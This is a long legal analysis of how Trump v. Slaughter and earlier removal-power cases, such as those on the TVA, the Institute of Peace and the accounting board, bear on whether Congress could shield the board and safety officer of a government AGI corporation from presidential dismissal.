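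Roberts's second argument drew on the First Congress, which debated in 1789 who could dismiss the Secretary of Foreign Affairs. Some members thought that the Senate had to agree, some thought that Congress could choose any rule it liked, and James Madison's group thought that the power already belonged to the President. The draft bill stated that the Secretary was "to be removable by the President." Madison's allies had that phrase deleted because it might imply that Congress was granting the power, and replaced it with a clause that assumed the President already had it. Roberts treated this "Decision of 1789" as recognition that the power comes from the Constitution. The case against for-cause protection depends heavily on his next step, which was to argue that Congress can no more limit this power than it can limit the veto or the power to pardon.

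Roberts also argued that if officers answer to the President, voters know whom to blame for bad government and can vote that person out. He added that a protected board is still subject to politics, because a board that depends less on the President tends to depend more on Congress. In support, he cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent in Slaughter. An AGI corporation would be especially exposed to congressional influence because it would need very large appropriations. Protecting its board from the President would leave a few committee chairs with considerable influence over it.

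By this reasoning, the FTC was an easy case. It administers some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties that have run into billions of dollars. Slaughter argued as a fallback that courts should uphold reasonable limits on dismissal, but Roberts thought this would let Congress take control of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. He said that all that was left of Humphrey's Executor was its remark about agencies with no executive power (see the next section), and that the Court overruled anything more. The opinion does not settle whether Congress can protect inferior officers from dismissal. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve.

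### What happens to the rest of the statute

The Court left the FTC in place. In a footnote, Roberts described the Court's usual practice of severing the invalid clause, which means striking out the rule on dismissal and leaving everything else in force. The commission therefore keeps every power Congress gave it, but the President can now dismiss its commissioners.

A court would presumably treat an AGI charter the same way. It would strike the limits on dismissal and leave the corporation with the same models, computing power and legal authority, without sending the charter back to Congress for reconsideration.

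Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about this result. Congress had given independent agencies great power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed presidents would not control them, but presidents now do. For example, he wrote, a business out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation but not a coordinated campaign by several. Congress can grant power by a simple majority but would struggle to take it back, because a President is likely to veto the bill and an override takes two thirds of each house. Gorsuch wants the courts to enforce stricter limits on what Congress may delegate.

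His concurrence ought to worry supporters of a shield more than the majority opinion does. Congress might give the board powers it would never knowingly give a President, such as a veto over private training runs, because it trusted the board to stay independent. If a court later struck down the board's protection from removal but left its powers in place, the President would gain control of those powers and could veto a bill to repeal them. The President would then be stronger than under a modest charter that had assumed presidential control from the start.

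Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that if the FTC had gained too much executive power since 1935, the Court could instead strike out the added powers and keep the protection from dismissal. An AGI corporation treated that way would stay independent but have less authority. The majority did not take up the idea, so severing the dismissal clause is the remedy to plan for.

### Sotomayor's case for leaving the choice to Congress

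Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the President to settle by statute. Congress creates every federal office below the presidency and vice presidency, so she saw no reason it could not also set reasonable terms for holding one. Even the English Crown had to accept limits Parliament put on its power to dismiss officials. Hamilton had written, while urging the states to ratify the Constitution, that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint."

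She read the events of 1789 more narrowly than Roberts. The House was arguing about whether the Senate had to take part in dismissals, and no version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit the President's reasons for firing an official. She quoted Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor whom the majority also cites, for the view that the First Congress did not deny itself that authority. She also pointed to the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress set up in 1790 to manage the national debt. Two of its five members were the Chief Justice and the Vice President, whom the President cannot fire.

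Roberts replied that the two questions of 1789 are the same, because Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives the President. That does not quite follow, because a President could hold a power by default and still have to use it within limits set by statute, which is roughly what Senator Daniel Webster thought in 1835. Sotomayor has the stronger argument about what the House voted for, but Roberts's case is stronger on how people later interpreted the vote. Madison said during the debate that Congress had no right to diminish the power, and Webster had come to agree by 1850.

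The dissent also has a strong argument from historical practice. Congress first gave a major regulatory commission for-cause protection in 1887, more than a dozen presidents accepted such laws, and the Court had approved them for 90 years. Roberts answered that repeating an unconstitutional practice does not make it lawful. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, although Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions over 50 years.

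Accountability is the majority's best argument, and the dissent does not fully answer it. Sotomayor listed other ways for presidents to influence a protected board, including naming its chair and shaping its budget, but none of them lets an elected official reverse a decision to release a dangerous model. But elections also have limits, since a second-term President will not face the voters again and voters can judge a decision only after it is made. That delay is tolerable with an ordinary regulator, because the next President can usually repeal a bad rule, but people who want a shield for AGI fear harm that a later election might not undo.

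Writing for the Court, Chief Justice Roberts refused to ask whether a limit on dismissal is reasonable, so the strength of Congress's reasons for one doesn't matter. Evidence that AGI is uniquely dangerous might persuade Congress to protect directors from being fired, but it would not help a court uphold that protection, at least where the directors exercise executive power.

### Control without dismissal

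Some scholars accept that the President must control the executive branch but doubt that this requires a power to fire people. *The Unitary Executive Without Inherent Presidential Removal Power*, which Harrison wrote before Slaughter, argues that the Constitution puts the President in charge of policy without giving him any particular means of control. So Congress may restrict dismissal if it provides an adequate substitute, such as binding orders with penalties for officials who disobey them. Harrison thinks this fits the debates of 1789 better than either of the usual positions, and it would explain why Congress can protect civil servants from political firings.

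Under his theory, a charter could protect AGI directors from dismissal as long as they had to follow the President's lawful instructions on policy. The President would still decide what the corporation did, but could not fire experienced directors to make room for friends. Congress and the public could also examine a written order more easily than a quiet threat.

Harrison also holds that Congress may not deliberately insulate policy choices from the President, so he considers independent agencies unconstitutional. He would therefore consider the example charter's board unconstitutional too, even though he rejects the Court's main premise about dismissal. A court could uphold the board only if it accepted that some executive policy can lie outside the President's control, and in Slaughter only the three dissenters accepted that.

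### The Tennessee Valley Authority

None of these arguments depends on whether the body is a commission or a corporation. An early example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which in 1938 had three directors with nine-year terms. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, publicly accused the other two, Harcourt Morgan and David Lilienthal, of dishonesty. They accused him of obstructing the corporation's work, including its defense against 18 utility companies whose lawsuit threatened its existence.

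Roosevelt summoned all three and questioned them on March 11, 18 and 21. Arthur Morgan refused to produce evidence and said he would answer only to a committee of Congress, and Roosevelt dismissed him. In *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman* (1938), Roosevelt explained that he could not give up his duty to see the laws faithfully executed, and that government would become unmanageable if subordinates could withhold facts from the President and deal only with Congress. He also said that a board needs room for dissent and should not "frighten a minority into acquiescence." According to Time's *Field of Doubt*, published the following year, a New Hampshire senator called the affair "an American Dreyfus case."

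Morgan sued for his salary, and the trial court ruled against him in *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (Taylor, 1939). On appeal he made the arguments that a fired director of a government AGI corporation would make today. He argued that Congress had given the directors nine-year terms so that no single President could remake the board, and that it had set up an independent corporation with the initiative of a private business. The statute mentioned only two ways to remove a director. Congress could do so by a resolution of both houses, and the President had to do so if a director hired or promoted people for political reasons. Morgan argued that these excluded any others.

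The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and neighboring states, rejected all of this. In *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (Simons 1940), it held that Congress must use plain words to limit the President's power to dismiss. Congress had done so in 1921 for the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, whose statute listed grounds for removal and ruled out any others except impeachment. Judge Charles Simons noted that the corporation built dams, generated electricity and managed public property, and that executive departments had earlier done much of this work. He called it "predominantly an administrative arm of the executive department" and held that *Humphrey's Executor* did not apply. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

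The first holding would not defeat the example charter, which explicitly limits dismissal. The second is more damaging to it. Simons wrote five years after Humphrey's Executor, when that decision was still in full force, and even then the corporate form did not protect Morgan. A corporation that builds data centers and runs AI models for the government would resemble the TVA much more than the FTC of 1935.

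Later presidents have not needed hearings to remove directors. In August 2020 Trump dismissed the TVA's chairman and another director because the corporation was replacing American technology workers with foreign ones. He threatened to remove more directors if the hiring continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump fires the Tennessee Valley Authority chair* (2020). He told reporters to treat the dismissals as a warning to "any federally appointed board," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Tennessee Valley Authority board members over outsourcing controversy*.

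The dismissals of 2025 did more harm to the corporation. The board began that year with six members and three vacancies, and it needed five members for a quorum, the minimum required to make decisions. Trump dismissed Michelle Moore first, on March 27. The TVA told the securities regulator that her appointment had ended "at the direction of the President," and gave no reason (Inside Climate News, *Trump Fires Clean Energy Leader From TVA Board*). Less than a week later, the remaining directors chose a new chief executive (Mattise, 2025, *America's largest public utility just appointed a new CEO*). The next day Trump dismissed the chairman, Joe Ritch, which left four directors and no quorum (Camacho, 2025, *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum*). Beth Geer's dismissal then left three.

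Without a quorum, the TVA board could no longer adopt the long-term energy plan due in May, according to the environmental group Sierra Club's *Trump's Intervention Leaves TVA Paralyzed Without Board Members* (2025). It also became harder to get a planned nuclear project to federal regulators, and Camacho (2025), in *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions*, called the firings "perfectly legal." On October 22, more than six months after the board lost its quorum, nominees were still appearing before the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025). A speaker complained in an opening statement there that Trump had fired three Democrats and upended a convention of bipartisan membership.

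The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices* (2026) describes a March 2026 memorandum in which Trump told the directors to cap every employee's total pay, including the chief executive's, at $500,000 a year if the corporation's own pay survey supports that. He had also complained about the chief executive's pay in 2020. Three directors had lost their seats in 2025, so those who remained would think hard before refusing.

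No court appears to have applied Slaughter to a government corporation. A case about the TVA is unlikely, because its statute has no for-cause removal clause to strike down. But the Congressional Research Service expects that the President can now fire members of dozens of commissions at will, and nothing in Roberts's reasoning would exempt a board because it runs a government corporation.

### The five presidential directors

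The example charter's presidential seats have the same arrangement that the Court struck down at the FTC, where five commissioners have seven-year terms and for-cause protection. Unless the corporation's work falls entirely outside executive power, a court would strike down the for-cause clause, and the President could dismiss all five directors at any time.

The four directors from universities and academies might not be protected from removal either, even if their appointments were valid. Roberts, answering Sotomayor's point about the Sinking Fund Commission, wrote that a President could have removed the Chief Justice and the Vice President from the commission, though not from their main jobs. By that reasoning, a President could remove a university's nominee from the board but not from a professorship.

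In the earlier example, a safety officer refuses to approve a model for military use. The President can now tell the five directors to overrule the officer or be fired. If they comply, their votes are enough, because they are a majority of the nine. If they refuse and the President fires them all, the four remaining directors would fall short of a TVA-style quorum of five, and the board could not approve the release or anything else. New directors would need the Senate's consent, and the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets presidents fill many posts temporarily, does not cover the boards of government corporations. The President could therefore paralyze the corporation within hours but might need months to gain control of it, or much less time with a friendly Senate.

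The seven-year terms would survive, but they would only limit how long a director may serve. Roberts endorsed that kind of term in a footnote about Madison, who proposed in 1789 that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a number of years "unless sooner removed by the President." An official with such a term depends on the President to stay in office and on the Senate to be reappointed.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed term once protected officials from being fired. Sotomayor cited research by Jane Manners and Lev Menand, two law professors, who found that people of the founding era understood a term of years to rule out earlier dismissal. An 1820 statute gave many officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, an odd choice of word if a term offered no protection. In Marbury v. Madison (1803), Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the President could not remove a justice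 of the peace with a five-year term at will. Roberts answered that justices of the peace in the District of Columbia exercised judicial power. Under his opinion, the argument is no longer available for officials with executive power.

The protection that remains is mostly practical. To replace directors whose terms have not expired, a new President must dismiss them openly and get the Senate to confirm successors. Some presidents will not think that worth the trouble. Gorsuch noted that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission never had written protection from dismissal, yet presidents generally left them alone. The TVA's bipartisan board depended on a similar custom until the spring of 2025.

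## Is building and running AGI an exercise of executive power?

Under Trump v. Slaughter, the President can dismiss at will only officials who exercise executive power. Congress could therefore still protect the directors of an AGI corporation from at-will dismissal if the corporation exercised no executive power. A corporation that did only basic research would probably qualify, but one that wrote binding rules for private laboratories or ran military operations would not. Training a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any in existence, is a closer question, but existing decisions somewhat favor treating it as executive power.

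### What Slaughter left open

Chief Justice Roberts discussed the limits of the ruling in Part III-B of his opinion. Justice Thomas declined to join that part and did not explain why, but it still had five votes. Roberts wrote that the FTC's work was so clearly executive that the Supreme Court did not need to define executive power. He added that some offices Congress creates carry no executive power, or no governmental power at all. His examples of bodies with congressional charters were the Boy Scouts of America, Georgetown University and a society of florists.

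These examples help an AGI project less than they seem to. Congress chartered the Boy Scouts, but the government does not choose their leaders or pay most of their bills. The examples show that a charter from Congress does not by itself confer executive power, but a corporation with directors named by the President and a budget from Congress differs from them in both leadership and funding.

Roberts also cited Buckley v. Valeo (1976), which is more useful. Congress had created the Federal Election Commission to administer campaign finance law, and congressional leaders chose four of the six voting members. The Appointments Clause does not let Congress choose officers of the United States, so the Court had to decide which of the commission's powers only such officers could exercise. Congress's appointees could investigate and could collect and publish information, because Congress could have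 given that work to one of its own committees. They could not sue violators, because deciding whether to sue is executive. They also could not write rules or decide which candidates qualified for public funds, because both were part of administering the law.

Buckley suggests asking, as a rough test, whether Congress could give the work to its own staff. Congressional researchers routinely study new technology, but no committee could fine a laboratory or break into a foreign computer network. The test is less helpful for work in between, such as running a data center.

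An AGI corporation might exercise executive power even if it never coerced anyone. Defenders of a shield might disagree, citing another line in Slaughter, where Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties." Coercion is enough to make work executive, but the postmaster in Myers suggests that it isn't necessary. Roberts noted that even Slaughter herself accepted that the President must be able to fire an official like that postmaster, and postmasters spend most of their time handling mail and selling stamps.

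### The Institute of Peace

The closest test so far involves the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress created in 1984 as an "independent nonprofit corporation" for research, education and training in resolving conflicts peacefully. The secretaries of state and defense and the head of the National Defense University automatically held three of the 15 voting seats on its board. The President appointed the other 12 directors with the Senate's consent, and they could not be government officers or employees. No more than eight voting directors could belong to one party. The President could dismiss an appointed director only for reasons such as malfeasance, or on the recommendation of other directors or of congressional committees.

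Congress also gave the Institute some financial independence. It could ask Congress for money directly, and the President's budget office could only comment on the request. Its Washington headquarters was funded with $70 million in private gifts and $99 million in public money.

On February 19, 2025, President Trump ordered the Institute to shrink to the minimum the law required. On March 14 the White House dismissed the appointed directors without giving any of the reasons in the statute. The same day, the three remaining directors replaced the Institute's president, George Moose, with Kenneth Jackson. Moose would not let Jackson into the headquarters, so on March 17 staff of the new Department of Government Efficiency took over the building with the help of law enforcement officers. The new leadership ended nearly all of the Institute's activities and gave the building to the government's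 property agency free of charge. The ousted directors valued it at $500 million in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

Firing directors had left the TVA's board unable to act, but the Institute's board had seats reserved for senior officials, which gave the President a board that could act immediately. An AGI corporation would likely have the same problem as the Institute if a cabinet member were added to its board, perhaps to keep it in touch with national security.

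Five of the dismissed directors sued. Judge Beryl Howell denied them an emergency order on March 19 because the Institute's unusual position made its status too hard to determine so quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. The government argued in *Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that there are only three branches and the Institute neither made laws nor decided cases, so it had to be executive. It also argued that the Institute used public money to extend American soft power, or influence without force. When President Reagan signed the 1984 act, he stated that it did not restrict his constitutional power to remove the directors. The directors replied that they neither executed the law nor carried out the President's duties in foreign affairs.

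Howell ruled for the directors on May 19. In her opinion, published on FindLaw as *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, she held that the Institute was part of the government but not of the executive branch. She considered it an independent think tank that supported both Congress and the executive. She added that even if the Institute belonged to the executive branch, it had so little executive power that the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* allowed Congress to protect its board. She reinstated the directors and declared the new leadership's actions void.

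On June 27, in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Howell's ruling while the government appealed. They focused on the Institute's work abroad. It had brought Palestinians and Israelis together to discuss Gaza's recovery after the war, received requests from the Philippine government to help arrange a ceasefire with rebels, and hosted informal talks with the Armenian and Azerbaijani embassies. The judges agreed with the government that brokering peace is plainly executive. They took a similar view of the Institute's grants to foreign scholars and its training for foreigners, because the statute described such work as serving the nation's interest in peace. Howell had relied on *Buckley*'s category of investigating and informing, but the judges thought the Institute did more than that and concluded that it exercised substantial executive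 power.

The judges took much of their evidence from statements that the directors themselves had submitted about the Institute's work. An AGI corporation could easily supply similar evidence against itself, because it would have to keep convincing Congress that it was useful to the country. The judges also used the statute's stated purpose. If drafters began a charter with findings about national security and a race with China, they would give a court an obvious reason to call the corporation's work executive.

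The order has a weakness, though, because private charities also mediate between governments and rebels. The Carter Center has done so for decades, and nobody thinks it exercises the President's power, so mediation cannot be executive in itself. The difference must be that the Institute mediated with federal money, for a purpose set by Congress and under the name of the United States. By the same reasoning, training an AI model would be executive when a federal corporation does it, even though OpenAI and Anthropic train models without exercising any executive power.

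A court could limit that reasoning to foreign affairs, where presidents have unusually broad authority. The order was also only a prediction, made in an emergency, of who would win the appeal.

### The Institute's case since the stay

The full appeals court declined to reconsider the stay in July 2025, and in September it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided Slaughter. The directors then asked the court to lift part of the stay because they feared for the Institute's assets, but the court refused in November. By early December the administration had renamed the Institute after Trump and put his name on the building (Price and Fields, 2025, *Trump added his name to the U.S. Institute of Peace building*).

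The directors have won one small victory since Slaughter. On September 30, 2026, a divided panel barred the administration from carving Trump's name into the facade until the court decides the appeal, according to Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasoning about who controls the Institute. The court scheduled arguments on the appeal for November and appears not to have decided it by early December. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that on November 17 a panel of the same court was weighing the removal of members of two obscure boards in light of Slaughter.

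Slaughter eliminated Howell's second reason, because having only a little executive power no longer helps. But her first reason is now somewhat stronger, because Roberts cited the same passage of Buckley to show that some work is not executive. The directors must now persuade the judges that the Institute has no executive power at all, which will be difficult given its work on ceasefires.

### Sorting the work of an AGI project

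An AGI project would do several kinds of work, and a court could treat each differently. Basic research is the least likely to count as executive. A corporation that studied how AI models reason, tested methods of controlling them and published the results would be informing Congress and the public, as Buckley allows. It would not decide anyone's rights or speak for the United States abroad.

A court would probably reject the argument that even pure research is executive power, but the argument is serious. Congress would have passed a law telling the corporation to do research, and executive power means carrying out the law. The government argued this about the Institute, saying that everything a federal body does under a statute is executive unless it is legislating or judging. That is hard to reconcile with Roberts's statement that some offices carry no executive power. Awarding grants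 to other researchers would be riskier, because Buckley treated decisions about who qualifies for public funds as part of administering the law.

Giving agencies advice is also fairly safe, as long as they are free to ignore it. The D.C. Circuit suggested in December 2025 that purely advisory bodies might be all that Humphrey's Executor still protected. Trump fired, without cause, two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*), and the pending case over those firings may clarify the limits. However, the board's statute contains no explicit rule about dismissal, so a court could decide the case without settling what counts as executive power.

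Suppose an agency asked the corporation's AGI which applicants should receive disability benefits and approved its answers automatically. The agency would still sign the decisions, but the corporation would in practice be making them. A court that looked at practical reality, as the Supreme Court did with Amtrak in 2015, could well call that an exercise of executive power.

Training a frontier model is the hardest activity to classify. The best argument that it is not executive is that it changes nobody's legal position. Training uses electricity, chips and data to make a product, as private companies also do, and the finished model might have no legal authority.

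The arguments that building and running AGI is an exercise of executive power are probably stronger today. The Sixth Circuit called the TVA an arm of the executive in 1940, when it mainly built dams and generated electricity. The Institute of Peace had no coercive power either, and three judges still thought the President had to control it. Training a model also involves choices that a telescope's builders do not face. The board would decide what the model values, which orders it refuses and how much risk is acceptable before the next run. If the model could design weapons or disable power grids, a court would find it hard to call those decisions mere research.

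Deciding who gets access to the model is more likely to be an exercise of executive power than training it is. Under the charter, the corporation would apply federal law to particular applicants, much as an agency does when it issues licenses or pays benefits. Roberts treated the FTC's power to fill in the details of vague statutes as executive, partly because courts have little role in the agency's discretionary choices. A charter that required the corporation to grant access "in the public interest" would give it similar discretion. Congress could reduce the problem by setting a price and requiring the corporation to serve every qualified customer in order, but few people would want to distribute AGI that way. Decisions about access for foreign governments would be even harder to defend as non-executive, because they would involve the corporation in diplomacy.

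There is little doubt that making binding rules for private laboratories is an exercise of executive power. The FTC's power to write rules that bind private parties was one of Roberts's main reasons for calling its work executive. If the AGI corporation could limit the size of a competitor's training run or penalize a competitor for ignoring a standard, the President could dismiss the corporation's directors at will.

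Military and offensive cyber operations are the clearest case of all, because the President has a second source of authority over them.

### The Commander in Chief

Article II makes the President Commander in Chief of the armed forces. If an AGI corporation controlled drones or attacked an enemy's networks, its board would direct military force. A board that could refuse an order during an attack, or continue an operation after the President had called it off, would share the President's command. Even a judge who doubted Slaughter's general rule would have reason to side with the President here.

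Congress still has considerable power over the military, because the Constitution lets it raise armies, fund them and make rules for them. It can decline to fund a weapon, and it could probably forbid the government to use the AGI corporation's models for certain military purposes. Such a law would restrict every official equally. A charter that allowed military use but left the final decision to a protected board would be much harder to defend, because it would move a command decision from the President to the board.

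Congress faced a similar choice after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the nuclear program from the Army to a civilian commission whose five members had for-cause protection. The commission could run the laboratories and factories, but Congress left decisions about weapons to the President, even though Humphrey's Executor was still good law and many people wanted to keep the bomb out of military hands. The President could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and it could make bombs only with his consent, renewed at least once a year.

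The safety officer in the example charter would therefore have a weak legal position when refusing to approve a model for military use. An objection based on a clear statutory ban would be stronger than one based on the officer's own judgment, because the President would have to disregard an act of Congress to override it. But the ban itself might interfere with the President's command.

### Does the shield fail only when the government uses the AGI?

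Roughly speaking, a shield would hold for a body that only does research and fail once the government puts the AGI to use, but the exact dividing line is not between research and use.

A developer's work does not become an exercise of executive power just because the government uses the product. The Air Force exercises executive power when it flies a fighter jet, but the company that built the jet does not. Likewise, an agency could use the AGI corporation's model without turning the corporation's researchers into executive officials. Who decides how the government uses the model matters more. If the corporation's board decides, the board exercises executive power, even if someone else operates the system.

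The corporation could also face a legal challenge before anyone used the model. A system capable of finding flaws in every bank's software would matter to national security even while unused. The decision to withhold it would affect defense and diplomacy, and a President could argue that only an official under presidential control should make that decision. A court might accept that argument even if the corporation had never offered the model to an agency.

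A research body's directors would also lose their protection from dismissal easily. Since exercising any part of the executive power is now enough to make them removable, Congress could expose them by adding one regulatory task to the body's duties. A court following Slaughter would probably strike down their protection and leave the new task in place. The President could then fire them over their research as well as their regulatory work. To keep the protection, a research body needs a narrow list of duties that Congress doesn't later expand.

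### Splitting research from use

A charter could try to solve the problem by dividing the work between two organizations. A research corporation would train and study models under a protected board, and a separate executive branch office would deploy them under an administrator whom the President could dismiss. This would at least keep the office's military and regulatory work from undermining the board's protection.

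The difficulty is deciding who controls the transfer of a finished model. A board that can refuse to hand it over controls what the government may use, which gives the President a strong claim to overrule the board. But if the office can demand any model at any time, the board cannot prevent a dangerous deployment, and preventing one was a large part of the reason for having a shield.

Congress might instead write a condition into the statute, such as forbidding a transfer until the model passes certain safety tests. But someone has to decide whether it has passed. The law in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) required the Comptroller General to determine how much federal spending had to be cut, and the President then had to order those cuts. The Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General's determination was executive work because it required interpreting the law and bound the President. A safety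 certificate that the President needed before using a model would look very similar.

A public report would be legally safer than a veto. The research board could test each model, publish what it found and tell Congress if the model was not ready, but the President could still deploy it. This fits Buckley's category of informing. It would also make a reckless deployment politically harder, because the President would have to overrule the experts openly, although much of the evidence might be secret.

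The board would keep its influence over training, including the values the model is trained to have and which orders it refuses. For people who fear that a President could use an obedient AGI against the country's own institutions, this influence may matter more than a veto over deployment. But a court may decide that these training choices are executive too, and once the executive office has a full copy of the model, it can retrain the model to obey orders that the board had trained it to refuse.

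## Can protection be given to the chief executive or safety officer instead of the board?

Congress can probably still protect the safety officer from being fired at will, as long as the board can overrule the officer's decisions. Protection for the chief executive is more doubtful. Since Trump v. Slaughter, the President can dismiss directors who exercise executive power, but the chief executive and the safety officer work under the directors, and the Supreme Court has sometimes let Congress protect people at that level. The main precedent against such protection is Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (2010), which struck down layered protection from removal.

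### The accounting board

Congress set up the accounting board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its five members regulated the firms that audit public companies. They could inspect those firms, write rules for the profession and impose fines of up to $15 million. But the statute made the board a private nonprofit corporation and declared that it was not a government agency, which allowed it to pay far more than the government does. Its chairman earned $673,000 a year at the time of the case.

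The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the members and could dismiss them only after a hearing and only for good cause, such as willfully breaking the law or abusing their authority. Everyone in the case also assumed that the President could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for cause. A President who wanted a board member gone therefore depended on the commissioners to find good cause, and could not replace the commissioners if they didn't find it.

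Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, sued after the board criticized its audits and opened an investigation. The board's private form made no difference because both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes and that its members were officers of the United States. The D.C. Circuit upheld the arrangement over a dissent by then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Enterprise Fund and Beckstead and Watts, LLP v. Public Company Accounting*.

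Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a President must be able to oversee the people who carry out the law. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Supreme Court Sarbanes-Oxley Decision*, he objected that the President could not remove a board member even after deciding that the member was neglecting his duties, because that judgment belonged to someone else. With one layer of protection, the President can at least hold the SEC responsible for how it supervises the board, but with two, the commissioners can say they also disliked the board's decision and had no legal grounds to dismiss anyone. Roberts also reasoned that if two layers were acceptable, Congress could add a third. At oral argument, the government's lawyer would not concede that even five would be too many.

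Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Stevens, Ginsburg and Sotomayor. He thought the second layer made little practical difference, because the SEC already approved the board's rules and budget and could change its penalties. Removing that layer would strengthen the SEC, not the President, who still could not dismiss the commissioners at will. Breyer also counted 573 senior officials in other agencies who seemed to have the same double protection, and worried about what would happen to them.

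His sharpest objection was that the first layer, the requirement that the President have a reason to dismiss an SEC commissioner, is not in any statute. The majority had accepted this unwritten protection and then used it to strike down the board's written protection. If the commissioners had served at will, there would have been only one layer.

The Court agreed with the accounting firm but left its regulator in place. It struck out the limits on dismissing board members and left the rest of the act "fully operative," even though Congress had included no clause providing for that, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court ‘Reinvigorates’ Separation of Powers with Ruling on SOX Board Removals*. The SEC could then dismiss members at will, which left only one layer of protection between them and the President, as the securities law commentator Jim Hamilton (2010) explained. The Court had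 removed the lower layer and kept the upper one, whereas Slaughter would do the reverse to an AGI corporation.

### Lower officials whom Congress may protect

Congress's power to protect inferior officers rests mainly on two old decisions. In one, *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Secretary of the Navy discharged a young engineer because the Navy did not need him, although a statute barred dismissal in peacetime without a court-martial. The justices held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also limit the officer's dismissal as it "deems best for the public interest." The D.C. Circuit relied on that principle in the accounting board's case, according to the question presented in the Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Co. Oversight Bd.* (2009).

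Morrison v. Olson (1988) involved a much more powerful official. After Watergate, Congress created independent counsels to investigate senior officials. A panel of judges appointed each counsel, and the Attorney General could dismiss one only for good cause. The Court upheld the arrangement 7–1. It treated the counsel as an inferior officer with a limited task, and asked whether the protection kept the President from doing the President's job. Justice Scalia, the lone dissenter, argued that the President must control all prosecution because it is purely executive.

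The Court has since moved closer to Scalia's view. The Congressional Research Service notes that its recent cases confined the exception to "inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority." An official may therefore be an inferior officer and still have too much power to qualify for protection.

Whether an officer is inferior depends on supervision. The Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) concerned a task force of 16 volunteer medical experts. Health insurers must cover, at no cost to patients, the preventive services that the task force rates A or B. A Texas business that objected to the coverage rules argued that people with so much authority were principal officers, whom the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm. Kavanaugh, now a justice, wrote for a 6–3 majority that they were inferior officers, so the Secretary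 of Health and Human Services could appoint them.

His two reasons were that the Secretary could dismiss the experts at will and could block a recommendation during the year or more before it took effect. According to the opinion, the Secretary can use the power of dismissal by asking the task force to withdraw a recommendation, replacing the members who refuse, and making the same request of the new members.

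Congress had called the task force "independent" and said its members should be free of political pressure where practicable. Kavanaugh held that this did not protect them from dismissal, because Congress must use very clear language to give that protection. An AGI charter would need to list the grounds for dismissing a safety officer, since calling the officer independent would not be enough.

*Braidwood* also explains how a protected official can still be an inferior officer. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who could be dismissed only for cause and whose decisions no superior in the executive branch could review. The Court held that officers appointed by a department head cannot have that much final authority. It fixed this by giving the director of the patent office the power to review the judges' rulings, and it left their job protection in place.

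### Counting the layers in the example charter

The charter as written has two layers of protection from removal, one for the presidential directors and one for the safety officer, which *Free Enterprise Fund* would have ruled out even before *Slaughter*. A court in 2010 would probably have kept the directors' protection and made the safety officer removable at will.

If the directors exercise executive power, *Slaughter* ends their protection from dismissal without cause, but they still need cause to dismiss the safety officer. That leaves one layer of protection, which *Free Enterprise Fund* does not forbid. *Slaughter* has therefore removed the best-established objection to protecting the people who work for the board.

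The four directors from universities and academies make it less clear how many layers of protection from removal there are. If the President could not dismiss them, they would partly restore the second layer, because a board that needed their votes could keep the safety officer in place against the President's wishes. Their appointments are the weakest part of the charter anyway, and a drafter who wants to protect the safety officer would do better to leave them out. If the President appointed every director, there would clearly be only one layer.

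Such a board would also have a stronger claim to choose the officer. Justice Alito doubted in 2015 that Amtrak was a department whose head could appoint an inferior officer. But *Free Enterprise Fund* had already held that the SEC was a department and that its commissioners together were the head, as Ballotpedia's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* summarizes. The Court reasoned that the SEC did not belong to any larger part of the executive branch. An AGI corporation outside every cabinet department would probably qualify as a department for the same reason.

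### Could the President dismiss the safety officer directly?

If the President can bypass the board and dismiss the safety officer personally, the remaining layer of protection is worthless. The Supreme Court did not decide in Slaughter whether the President can do this. Roberts mentioned inferior officers only in passing, when he discussed Morrison, and neither overruled nor reaffirmed Morrison or Perkins.

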